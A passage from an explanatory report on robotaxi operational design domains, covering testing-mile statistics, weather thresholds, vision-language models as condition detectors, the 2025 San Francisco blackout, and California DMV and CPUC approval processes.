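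The race is a simpler explanation for the dates than a software improvement that month or enough data from each new hour to justify adding the next, though both are possible. Most likely, safety concerns led Tesla to restrict its hours, and demand influenced how quickly it lifted the restriction.

Cruise's history shows that it also helps to check exactly what a limit applies to. If a company's cars carry unpaid passengers at noon without a driver, a ban on paid rides at noon means that a regulator has not yet approved them, not that the cars can't handle daytime traffic. A company that keeps even its empty cars off a road probably has an engineering reason.

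The amount of business a company gives up is also a clue to why it set a limit. Cruise's first hours excluded the whole working day, which no taxi company would choose for profit, so the likely reasons are safety and regulatory caution. The reason for Zoox's current break from 2 a.m. to 7 a.m. is less clear. Few people want rides then, and the cars need time for charging and cleaning, so a break would make sense even if the system drove well at 4 a.m.

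Sometimes a service boundary is drawn as a joke. Tesla gave its October 2026 Houston area the shape of a rocket, which can't match the edge of what the cars can handle. The joke would be harmless if Tesla had already tested a larger area and drawn the rocket inside it. But according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’*, the creator of Robotaxi Tracker, which follows the service, said that the map included downtown spots Tesla would not serve. The app also quoted 40 minutes for a two-block trip. A rider there could be inside the published area and have no useful service.

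### Four services in December 2026

The table below compares four American services in one city each. Compton counted 14 cities with Waymo service by early September, and Tesla reached its eighth city, Fort Worth, on November 3, according to Sina's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (2026). The Zoox entry comes from Maxwell's *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco* (2026), and the Motional entry comes from Modern Robotics & A.I. For Tesla, RTTNews' *Tesla Launches Robotaxi Service In Austin* reported the start of unsupervised service across the metropolitan area.

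| Service | Area | Hours, roads and access | Person on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, San Diego | Recently extended to La Jolla, Clairemont and University City | Open to anyone; state approval covers all hours and road types | None |
| Zoox, San Francisco | Much of the city, with eight neighborhoods added in December | 7 a.m. to 2 a.m. daily; members of a waitlisted program only | None |
| Tesla, Austin | Metropolitan area, including the racetrack | Until 2 a.m.; no highways for the Cybercab model as of September | None |
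| Motional, Las Vegas | The Strip, Downtown and the Town Square shopping area | No airport trips; riders book through Uber | None since December 2 |

Limits on which roads a robotaxi can use can make trips much longer than riders would expect from the service-area map. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, reports that a passenger said a 10-minute trip took 70 minutes because the car could not use highways. Both ends of the trip were inside the service area. Waymo's approval covers freeways, but the company suspended freeway rides in May 2026 over problems with construction zones, so the approval doesn't guarantee that riders can take a freeway route.

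Robotaxi service areas often exclude airports because curb traffic is heavy and a separate authority controls the curb. Motional's cars do not yet go to the Las Vegas airport, while Waymo added San Antonio's in October with the public support of the city's airport director.

### What 50,000 test miles can show

Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a maker of light-duty vehicles now needs at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads for its first deployment permit and 25,000 to extend the approved domain. Low-speed vehicles need 10,000 in either case. The miles must be spread "throughout the intended operational design domain". For a first permit, a vehicle designed to run without a driver must log them under a driverless testing permit. For an extension, miles with a test driver aboard can also count.

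If *n* miles of driving produce no events of some kind, such as serious crashes, the 95% upper bound on the rate of those events is about 3/*n* per mile. This assumes that the events happen independently at a constant average rate of *r* per mile, so the probability of seeing none in *n* miles is *e*^(−*rn*). Setting this probability to 5% gives *r* = ln(20)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

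If a robotaxi service drives 50,000 miles without a serious crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on its serious crash rate is 3/50,000, or one per 16,700 miles. If it drives only 25,000 miles without one, the bound is one per 8,300 miles. An American driver covers 50,000 miles in roughly four years, and few people would accept a driver who might have a serious crash every 16,700 miles.

Deaths are far rarer, at about 1.2 per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads in recent years. Driving 50,000 miles without a death shows with 95% confidence only that a system's death rate is below about 6,000 per 100 million miles, which is 5,000 times the national average. To show with the same confidence that a system kills no more often than the average, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death. Even a system 100 times as deadly as the average would have a 94% chance of driving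 50,000 miles without killing anyone.

The evidence is even weaker for any one set of conditions, because the test miles are spread across the whole domain. If 2% of them are in heavy rain at night, the company has 1,000 miles in those conditions, and driving them without an event rules out only rates above one event per 333 miles. The calculation also assumes that the system stayed the same throughout, although developers update their software during testing.

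Larger fleets soon pass the minimum, but even they need a long time to collect much evidence about deaths. Tesla announced more than a million unsupervised miles in September 2026, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). If there had been no serious crashes in those miles, the upper bound on the serious-crash rate would be one per 333,000 miles, still about 250 times the national death rate.

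Cruise's case shows how easily people can read too much into a short driving record, whether they conclude that it is safe or unsafe. San Francisco argued in 2023 that Cruise's rate of injury crashes looked much higher than that of human drivers, citing four in an estimated 790,000 miles. Four crashes in that distance give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 13 per million miles. The CPUC objected to the small sample and to the comparison with a national average that mixes rural highways with city streets. It also noted that three of the four crashes happened with a safety driver aboard. Those objections are fair, but they apply equally to the commission's own remark that the data showed a good safety record. According to the CPUC, commissioner John Reynolds was more careful on the day of the vote, saying that "we do not yet have the data" to judge the vehicles against human drivers.

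The minimum is best understood as a check for gross failures and a way to ensure that the company has driven in the area it wants to serve. Most of the evidence of safety has to come from the rest of the application. The California DMV requires a safety case that covers hardware and software faults, the system's behavior when nothing has failed, its artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations. The department may bring in outside experts to review it. A first-time applicant for a Level 4 permit must also submit a year's reports of collisions, braking events and immobilized vehicles.

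A short test is more informative when it measures frequent events. If a car brakes abruptly once every 1,000 miles, a 50,000-mile test produces about 50 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 30%. An engineer can also examine each case to see what the system misjudged. But abrupt braking is only a stand-in for injuries, and a car that brakes smoothly could still fail to see a pedestrian.

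Simulation can produce rare situations on demand, and the DMV accepts it as support for the updated safety case in an extension. Its value depends on how well the simulated streets match the real ones. Driving in other cities adds miles too, but a record from Phoenix is weak evidence of how a robotaxi will handle San Francisco's light-rail crossings. Heavy trucks need 500,000 test miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one, and the state lets a company drive up to 400,000 of each elsewhere. It makes no such allowance for light vehicles.

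## Keeping the vehicle inside its limits

A company has to keep every car within its chosen streets and hours throughout every trip. Checking only at the start is not enough, because a road that is open when the customer requests a ride may flood ten minutes later. The hypothetical theater-district service, which operates until 1 a.m. and in rain of up to 7.6 millimeters an hour, shows how several checks work together.

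### One trip from request to drop-off

When a customer requests a ride, the app checks the pickup point and destination against the service area and rejects the request if either is outside. It also has to estimate when the trip will end. If service ends at 1 a.m., the app should reject a 20-minute ride that starts at 12:50 a.m.

The routing software then looks for a path on a map stored as a network of road segments that meet at junctions. It removes every segment the cars may not use: freeways, rail crossings, the blocks around the hospital and, because it is dark and raining, River Road. It then picks the fastest route through the remaining segments. Removing a segment is safer than marking it as slow, because software that only marks River Road as slow will send cars down it once traffic elsewhere gets bad enough. If no path remains, the app has to refuse the trip even though both ends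 are inside the service area.

The company's fleet system can narrow the choice further with live restrictions, such as closing a neighborhood or halting new trips everywhere. Waymo tracked a storm and reduced its fleet before the storm reached the Bay Area on November 18, 2026, then paused service around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the pause came after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Regulators can also impose restrictions. The same week, the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways after trouble in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

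The car makes the last check itself, while driving. It compares its position with the map and uses its sensors to detect rain, spray and standing water and to estimate how far ahead they can see. This is the only check that uses current conditions on the street the car is on.

Detecting a hazard does not help if the car then responds badly. On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car detected flood water that might be impassable on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo recalled its software and, as an interim remedy, tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, according to NHTSA's acknowledgment of the recall (2026). Waymo was using the fleet system to keep cars away from flood water, which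 they could detect but did not reliably stop for. That works only if the company can predict where the water will be, which the November storm showed is hard.

### Thresholds and margins

*ODD monitoring* means continually comparing current conditions with the limits of the ODD. Location and time are fairly easy to monitor because the car has a map, a satellite position and a clock. Weather is harder because measurements are imprecise and arrive late, and the car needs time to respond.

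If the evening service waited for the gauge to read 7.6 millimeters an hour, its cars would be outside their ODD before they could park. Suppose that the gauge reports every five minutes and may read up to 0.4 too low, that a car needs up to five minutes to reach a legal parking space, and that local records show rain increasing by at most 0.1 millimeters an hour each minute. In the worst case, the rain rises for ten minutes after a reading that seemed acceptable. The company should therefore stop its service at

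7.6 − (10 × 0.1) − 0.4 = 6.2 millimeters an hour.

That margin allows for delay and error, but if the rain hovers around 6.2, the service would close and reopen repeatedly, sending cars to the curb each time. Engineers avoid this by setting a lower threshold for reopening, as in a thermostat. The gap between the two thresholds is called *hysteresis*. The last column below shows a service that closes at 6.2 and reopens only after three readings in a row at or below 5.2.

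| Time | Gauge reading (mm/h) | Single threshold at 6.2 | Close at 6.2, reopen at 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | 5.0 | Open | Open |
| 9:35 | 5.4 | Open | Open |
| 9:40 | 5.9 | Open | Open |
| 9:45 | 6.4 | **Closed** | **Closed** |
| 9:50 | 6.0 | Open | **Closed** |
| 9:55 | 6.3 | **Closed** | **Closed** |
| 10:00 | 6.1 | Open | **Closed** |
| 10:05 | 6.5 | **Closed** | **Closed** |
| 10:10 | 6.0 | Open | **Closed** |
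| 10:15 | 5.6 | Open | **Closed** |
| 10:20 | 5.1 | Open | **Closed** |
| 10:25 | 4.7 | Open | **Closed** |
| 10:30 | 4.5 | Open | Open |

With a single threshold, the service closes three times for a total of 15 minutes, while with two thresholds it closes once for 45 minutes. The highest reading was 6.5, so the rain never exceeded 6.9 even if the gauge was reading low, and the cars could have driven all evening without leaving their ODD.

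The customer from the theater is in the car when the service closes at 9:45. If her home is four minutes away, the car can finish the trip within the five minutes that the margin allows. If it is ten minutes away, the car should pull over, and she will have to find another way home in the rain. To finish every 15-minute trip, a company would have to allow for 20 minutes of rising rain and stop accepting requests when the gauge reached 5.2 (7.6 − 2.0 − 0.4). Her request at 9:30, when the gauge was at 5.0, would have narrowly qualified.

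A margin on rain-gauge readings works only if rain increases slowly. A cloudburst can go from drizzle to 30 millimeters an hour almost at once, and no sensible margin will cover that. The car then has to detect the change itself and stop, and it is outside its operational design domain until it has stopped.

### False alarms and missed exits

A monitor can miss that the car has left its operational design domain, so the car keeps driving in conditions it wasn't designed for. It can also raise a false alarm and interrupt a trip unnecessarily. Making the monitor more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms.

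False alarms can outnumber real ones because cars spend nearly all their time inside the ODD. Suppose a car is outside it for one minute in every 1,000, and its monitor flags 99% of those minutes but also wrongly flags 1% of the minutes inside. In 100,000 minutes of driving, the monitor flags 99 of the 100 minutes outside and 999 minutes inside, so about ten out of eleven alarms are false.

Ignoring an alarm until it has lasted several seconds removes many false alarms, but it delays the response to real ones by the same amount. Companies can't simply accept the false alarms either, because a car that stops abruptly in dense traffic for no reason may cause the kind of crash the monitor is meant to prevent.

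### Recognizing conditions with vision-language models

A rain gauge measures one condition, but a city ODD may also depend on worn lane markings, gravel, damaged signs and many other things. Building a separate detector for each takes a great deal of work. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models, general-purpose AI models that accept both images and text, could recognize ODD attributes from photographs and written labels without special training. If this worked, engineers could add an attribute to the ODD by writing a sentence.

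The researchers collected ten photographs for each of 232 attributes, 2,320 in all. The attributes covered scenery, road markings, signs, weather and what they called trigger conditions, such as a sign that has become hard to read. The researchers left out pedestrians and vehicles, which existing detectors already handle well. Each photograph had one correct label, and the score was *recall*, the share of photographs for which the model named that label.

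The recall of OpenAI's GPT-4o depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. It was 0.40 when the model received all the labels in a single list, 0.59 when the researchers split the task among five "experts", each with its own labels, and 0.73 when they added step-by-step criteria for each expert. Asking the model to check its own answers reduced recall to 0.36. Asking it to identify the type of street first, and then look for things that belong on such a street, reduced recall to 0.22, because a mistake about the street led to mistakes in the rest of the answer.

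With the best instructions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.73, GPT-4o 0.72, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 0.67 and the smaller Molmo-72B 0.45. Maverick scored highest on weather, at 0.77 against Gemini's 0.69, but only 120 of the photographs showed weather, so that difference could be due to chance.

Even the best models missed more than a quarter of the attributes. Ünal and colleagues concluded that the models are not good enough to be a car's only ODD sensor, but could help with work done beforehand, such as auditing a route, where a person can catch mistakes.

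A second test, on a public collection of street images with fewer and more familiar categories, also counted false alarms. Recall was higher than in the first test. For every 1,000 objects present, the published rates imply that GPT-4o missed 78 and raised about 200 false alarms, while Gemini missed 23 and raised about 400. The researchers preferred GPT-4o because an unnecessary stop is itself a hazard. That choice makes sense for an ordinary road sign, but Gemini's extra false alarms might be worth accepting if the object were a flooded lane.

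Performance on the road could be worse than these scores, because the photographs mostly showed daytime scenes in which the attribute was easy to see, and the researchers tuned their instructions on the same photographs they used to compare the models. On the other hand, a car gets many looks at the same wet street, which could help, and newer models would probably do better than the four tested, which all date from 2025 or earlier. The best method is fine for an audit but slow for a moving car, because it used more than 24,000 tokens (chunks of text) of instructions per photograph and submitted each photograph five times.

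### What the car does at the boundary

The mildest response is to slow down. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that slows from 35 to 25 mph needs about half the braking distance on the same surface. Slowing also gives the sensors more time to examine the road ahead. Slowing down helps in rain and fog, but it doesn't keep a car from entering a closed street.

Rerouting can avoid a hazard in a known place, such as a flooded underpass, if the car gets the information early enough to turn off and other roads are open. In a storm that covers the whole city, every route may be equally bad.

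The car can also request remote assistance. A person looking through its cameras may recognize that a puddle is shallow or that a police officer is waving traffic through. This requires a working data connection and someone free to answer. If the car waits in a traffic lane, it holds up the vehicles behind it.

If the trip can't continue, the car should pull over, ideally into a legal parking space, but a crowded or narrow street may have no room. Stopping in the lane is the last resort because it leaves passengers in traffic and may block a bus or a fire engine. But it takes the least driving and is sometimes the only safe choice, for example after a sensor failure.

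Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the SAE definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, so that a company cannot count just any stop as one. In his view, a system that pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, when a human driver would not, is arguably Level 3 because it relies on a person to resolve the situation. A system that keeps moving safely or reaches a proper minimal risk condition while it waits would be Level 4. SAE's definition of Level 4 depends on who performs the fallback, so Smith's argument depends on whether stopping in traffic counts as performing it.

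### What a manufacturer must certify in California

To get a deployment permit in California, a manufacturer must identify its ODD and certify that it has designed its vehicles to be "incapable of operating" in autonomous mode in areas outside it. The state's DMV kept this requirement in its 2026 rules and expanded related ones. The manufacturer must list common or restricted conditions in which the vehicles cannot operate reliably or at all, or explain how they safely leave autonomous mode when they encounter such conditions. The DMV's examples include snow, fog, black ice, wet roads, construction zones, traffic and limits by location or road type. Under the 2026 rules, the manufacturer must also explain how the system recognizes weather bad enough to require a minimal risk condition.

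The manufacturer must describe what the system does when the vehicle is outside its ODD or meets a listed condition. Acceptable responses include handing over to a driver or remote driver, moving out of the traffic lanes, stopping automatically, and continuing to a safe stopping place. For a vehicle without a driver, the manufacturer must also explain what happens if the communication link fails.

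The certification that a car can't operate outside its ODD refers to areas, which software can enforce in advance by using a map to keep the car within a boundary. Fog can form during a trip, so for weather the most a manufacturer can honestly promise is that the car will detect the change and respond within a certain time. This is why a manufacturer can make the certification and still describe what the car does outside its ODD.

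The certification also covers only the car's design, so it could still be true if a mapping error put a car on a street outside its domain. The DMV doesn't test each geofence itself, so outsiders would learn of such an error mainly from an incident. A more useful certification might include the results of deliberate attempts to send cars across the boundary and the measured delay between a change in the weather and the car's response.

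### Ordering a fleet out of an area

Since July 1, 2026, police officers, dispatchers and other first responders in California have been able to set a temporary boundary by sending a company an *emergency geofencing message*, according to the statute as FindLaw reproduces it. The sender identifies a place by address, intersection, coordinates or any other ordinary means, and directs the company's vehicles to leave or avoid it. The sender must also state how long the restriction will last and may extend it. The company must pass the direction to its fleet within two minutes.

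The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, not to the cars' departure. In an earlier, stricter draft, California DMV (2025) proposed to prohibit autonomous vehicles from operating in the area until the agency that sent the message allowed them back. According to the department's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that this went beyond the statute, and the department agreed. Under the final definition, a company that promptly tells its cars to leave appears to comply with the message, even if one of them is still stuck there half an hour later.

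The DMV has nonetheless warned that it may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its vehicles violate a geofence, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. It is unclear how the department would treat a car that received the order but could not carry it out. The draft gave firefighters a better guarantee on paper, but a stalled car still could not comply.

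The statute also requires a telephone line on which emergency officials can reach a person within 30 seconds. That person must be able to immobilize the car, have it move as the official directs, or let the official move it. In July 2026 NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, warned robotaxi companies to stop blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of the month, according to KOGO's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026).

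### The San Francisco blackout

None of those requirements was in force on December 20, 2025, when a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for a response.

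This worked for several hours. Some signals were out by noon, and Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that its cars had no notable problems with them at first. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, and answers slowed. Cars stood at intersections where the signals were out, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park its cars or return them to the depot. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

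Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Only 829 Waymo cars drove there during those hours, an average of nearly two stops per car, though city accounts sometimes give 1,593 as the number of stalled cars. Waymo said that some of the stops came from ordinary congestion and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 retrievals. SFCTA also reported that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

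City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. So the fleet-wide figures Waymo gave the commission are relevant but don't describe the worst of what happened.

A remote assistance service can run smoothly for hours and then fall behind when requests arrive faster than operators can answer them. Suppose ten remote operators can each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 20. If cars send 15 requests a minute, nobody waits long. If they send 25, the queue grows by five every minute. After half an hour 150 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait seven and a half minutes. Each waiting car may also block others, which then need help too. These figures are invented because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each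 car.

Smith suspected that poor triage made the delays worse. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so someone would have had to free them in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats every car's request separately. He also suggested that the cars might have lost their wireless connections. The outage affected cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), but Waymo attributed the delays to the backlog.

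During the blackout, Waymo's cars stayed within their ODD as written. The approved statement covered every type of road, all hours and all weather except widespread snow or ice, and it had no field for electricity, traffic signals or the data connection. A geofence or a closing time would not have helped, because nobody could have known the day before where the power would fail. Each car could handle a dark signal, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. The limit Waymo exceeded was the number of cars it could help at once. A single car's sensors can't detect when the fleet reaches that limit, so the fleet system has to.

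Waymo set up an internal alert for sudden increases in cars' requests for confirmation at dark signals, so that staff can react sooner. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which informs the cars of the outage and reduces the number of requests. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that the company had also improved its staffing for major incidents. Waymo introduced the requests out of caution, however, and without one the car decides alone. The cars' 7,000 crossings at dark signals are some evidence that they can manage, although a person approved an unknown share of them.

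Better handling of blackouts doesn't prepare a fleet for other citywide disruptions. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the fireworks in the Presidio, a park in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) reported that, ahead of Fleet Week in October, transit officials barred Waymo pickups and drop-offs near parts of the waterfront and put much of the Embarcadero off limits. A map boundary works well for events that officials can foresee, such as a festival with a published date.

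Tesla used the blackout against Waymo in a CPUC proceeding on new rules for driverless passenger services. Tesla (2026) told the commission that the outage had not affected its own cars, which completed every ride that day, and that Waymo's stoppages raised important questions about fleet reliability. But Tesla's cars in San Francisco had human drivers using a Level 2 system, who could deal with each dark signal, so the completed rides are not evidence of how a driverless Tesla would have coped. In the same filing, Tesla agreed with Lyft that cars with Level 2 systems should stay outside the commission's autonomous vehicle programs because California law does not class them as autonomous. Tesla also praised its practice of employing remote operators only in the United States. This point is weak too, because Waymo described a problem with the number of requests, and assistants in Texas would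 have faced the same queue.

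## Getting the limits approved and extended

A robotaxi company in California needs approval from two agencies. The DMV decides whether its cars may drive themselves on public roads, and in what conditions. The CPUC then decides whether the company may charge passengers. To serve a new area, the company has to go back to both. For Waymo's latest extension, the CPUC's approval came almost nine months after the DMV's.

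### What the DMV approves

Under the 2026 rules in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the company proposes the limits of its own ODD. It also describes its safety case, lists the conditions its cars can't handle and pays a fee of $3,275. The department can accept the proposal, refuse it or ask for more information. It sets some of the limits itself only for heavy trucks, which must stay on specified routes and off most local streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less. The DMV explained that it wanted to prevent needless detours through sensitive areas such as residential neighborhoods.

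The DMV has 30 business days to tell an applicant that something is missing. Once the application is complete, it has another 30 to point out defects. An applicant who has not fixed them within a year of filing has to start again. For cars without drivers, the department must also give public notice and wait 30 days before approving. The rules set no deadline of their own for the final decision.

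The department approves a complete application if it is satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". Under the older text, the test was whether the vehicles were "safe to operate on public roads". The new wording is more realistic, since nothing on a public road is perfectly safe. "Exacerbating injury" probably refers to a 2023 crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian it had just run over. The new test covers only physical harm, so a system that sometimes blocks a bus lane for an hour could pass.

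Waymo probably needed less documentation to get its current ODD approved than a new applicant would. The DMV approved it in November 2025, five months before adopting the new rules, and the requirement to describe a safety case appears to be new. Under the old rules, applicants had to submit a summary of testing in the intended ODD, including the miles driven, the test methods and the cause of every collision that injured someone or did more than $1,000 of damage. Waymo may have submitted more than that.

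### Which changes need a new application

Companies need the DMV's permission only for certain changes. These are a new automation level, road type, geographic area or vehicle model, a change to the approved days or hours, the removal of a restricted condition, and a top speed increase of more than 15 mph.

| Change the service wants | New DMV application? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Close at 2 a.m. instead of 1 a.m. | Yes | Different hours |
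| Serve the blocks around the hospital | Yes | New area |
| Use the freeway | Yes | New road type |
| Use River Road on rainy nights | Yes | Removes a restricted condition |
| Add a second vehicle model | Yes | New model |
| Buy 50 more cars of the same model | No | Fleet size is not on the list |
| Stay off a street it may use | No | The approved domain does not change |

Every change that requires an application carries the same 25,000-mile testing minimum, so adding one hour of service requires as much test driving as adding a city. That seems disproportionate. The rule on speed is more lenient. A company approved for 35 mph can apparently go to 50 mph without applying if its permit already covers the roads, although a car's braking distance at 50 mph is about twice as long as at 35.

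These rules encourage a company to ask for as much as possible at the start. Waymo's approved statement excludes so little that the company would have to reapply to the DMV for only a few changes, chiefly new places and new vehicles, and its latest application was for exactly those. A cautious company that limits its operating hours has to apply again whenever it wants to extend them. A broad statement therefore requires fewer applications, but it tells riders little.

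### What the CPUC approves

California's legislature has not passed a law specifically about robotaxi service. Smith and Wansley explain that the CPUC instead built its program on its existing power over charter-party carriers, a broad category of companies that carry passengers by prior arrangement. The agency could not use the narrower category that covers Uber and Lyft because the law defines those companies as connecting passengers with drivers.

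A company that wants to charge for driverless rides needs a carrier permit, insurance, the DMV's deployment permit and a Passenger Safety Plan. The plan describes how the company will limit the risks of riding without a driver. It must explain how passengers find and enter the right car, how they reach a person during the ride, what staff do if someone outside the car threatens a passenger, and how all this works for passengers who are blind or use a wheelchair. If strangers will share a car, the plan must also cover assault and harassment.

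The company submits the plan with an *advice letter* describing what it wants to do, a procedure modeled on the one the commission uses for utilities. The public has 20 days to protest or support the letter, and the company may reply. A first application for driverless service is a "Tier 3" letter, on which the commissioners vote. For a later change that would "materially affect the approaches" in its plan, the company sends a "Tier 2" letter, and the commission's staff decide. Staff can decide these letters because they are supposed to raise only the technical question of whether the commission has already authorized this kind of change.

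A company must go through the Tier 2 process to extend its ODD. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which commissioner Matthew Baker proposed in September, keeps this requirement. In the commission's driverless pilot program, where companies carry passengers for free, a company only has to inform the commission of a change to its ODD within one business day.

A company entering one of the CPUC's programs has to attest that its fleet has driven in California for 30 days. Baker also settles a smaller dispute over whether companies must do this again when they extend their limits. The Los Angeles Department of Transportation wanted a new attestation for some extensions, such as the first use of freeways, and San Francisco's county transportation authority wanted one whenever an extension materially affected the safety plan. Waymo and Zoox objected that they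 already had the road experience the rule is meant to give new entrants, and Baker agreed.

Los Angeles had the stronger argument in principle, because driving on city streets teaches a company little about merging at 65 mph. The DMV later banned Waymo from freeways (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026), which suggests that the difference between city and freeway driving matters. But 30 more days would probably not have revealed the problem, because Waymo had offered freeway rides for about six months before it suspended them.

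### Waymo's extensions

Waymo filed its first advice letter for driverless service on December 12, 2022, when its approved domain covered San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. The commissioners approved the letter 241 days later, on August 10, 2023. The three extensions since then went to staff instead of the commissioners. The dates come from the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

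| Extension | DMV approval | Waymo's letter | CPUC approval | Days from DMV to CPUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | Jan. 11, 2024 | Jan. 19, 2024 | Mar. 1, 2024 | 50 |
| More of the Peninsula and San José | Mar. 17, 2025 | Mar. 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 63 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, plus the Ojai vehicle | Nov. 21, 2025 | Jan. 28, 2026 | Aug. 14, 2026 | 266 |

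Waymo's own ODD statement dates the 2025 approval to May 1. The commission's date is more reliable because the commission issued the approval.

The last column overstates how long the CPUC took, especially for the latest extension, because it includes the days before Waymo wrote to the commission. Waymo wrote within 8 days of the DMV's approval in 2024 and within 9 days in 2025, but waited 68 days after the approval of November 2025. Staff took 42, 54 and 198 days from the date of Waymo's letter. The latest review was still more than three and a half times as long as the previous one.

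Staff spent the first 93 of those 198 days on the original letter and the protests. On May 1 they asked Waymo for more information about how it keeps unaccompanied minors out of its cars and how it protects riders during major service disruptions. Waymo answered in 14 days. Staff then opened a shorter comment period, which closed on May 28 without a protest. They approved the extension 78 days later but did not explain the wait in their letter.

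The CPUC's question about disruptions is the best evidence that a second review can add something. The San Francisco blackout happened on December 20, 29 days after the DMV approved the larger area, so the DMV could not have considered it. When the CPUC asked about disruptions, Waymo described its incident response teams, how it limits a disruption and how it keeps riders informed, and staff found this responsive. But staff were reviewing the safety of the people inside the cars, and it was outside their role to consider whether a fleet that stalls across a city should expand to several more cities.

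Staff approval is not always final. Several protesters asked for a review of the 2024 extension, but the commissioners upheld it that June. San Francisco challenged the original 2023 approval in court and lost, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Policies, Processes, and Rules*.

Service also does not necessarily start when it is approved. On the day of the August 2026 decision, CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego* described rides in those two cities as still to come.

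### The San Diego protests

Twenty-nine organizations and individuals wrote in support of Waymo's January 2026 letter, including chambers of commerce, groups for blind people, bicycle coalitions and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. The two protests came from the San Diego Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), which runs the region's buses and trolleys and regulates its taxis, and from its taxicab advisory committee.

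The MTS objected that Waymo's cars might stop on streets or trolley tracks and delay its services, citing the San Francisco blackout. It also objected that Waymo would harm the taxi industry and that cities and counties had no say in whether driverless services came to them. The taxicab committee argued that the service would put drivers out of work and widen the gap between taxis, which answer to local regulators, and app-based services, which mostly do not. The committee asked the CPUC to deny the request.

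The CPUC's rules allow six grounds for protesting an advice letter:

1. The company did not give proper notice.
2. The request would break a law or a commission order, or lacks a basis in one.
3. The letter contains material errors or omissions.
4. The same request is already before the commission in a formal proceeding.
5. The request needs a formal hearing or is otherwise unsuited to an advice letter.
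6. The request is unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory.

A protester cannot use the last ground to reargue what the commission has already decided. Protesters also cannot object on policy grounds to a request that follows the commission's rules.

Staff rejected both protests under those restrictions. They wrote that competition with taxis and local control were matters of broad policy, and that the protesters were trying to reopen the 2020 decision that created the paid program. They said the DMV was responsible for deciding whether the cars can operate safely on public roads. The remaining question was whether Waymo's Passenger Safety Plan covered everything required, and Waymo had pointed out in its reply that neither protester claimed it was incomplete.

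Staff seem to have applied the rules correctly, but the result is unsatisfactory for the trolley complaint. They referred it to the DMV, whose test is about accidents and injuries, and a car that sits on a trolley track for 40 minutes may injure nobody. The DMV does collect reports of immobilized vehicles, so it has some of the relevant evidence. But neither agency has to consider the delay itself, a gap San Francisco also ran into in 2023.

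The MTS might have done better with the third ground. For example, it could have argued that the plan left out instructions for passengers whose car stops on the tracks with a trolley approaching. Staff would have had to examine that argument because it was about the plan. It would have protected people in the car more than people waiting for the trolley, but the remedy, keeping cars off the tracks, is much the same.

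### Whether cities should have a say

Companies must currently give cities written notice of where and when they will operate, but they do not need the cities' consent. Many cities want more say. The San Diego City Council voted unanimously on September 14, 2026, to urge the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* reported that ride-hail drivers and local officials made a similar request to the CPUC. In November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station, local transportation officials again called for more control, according to Murga's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026).

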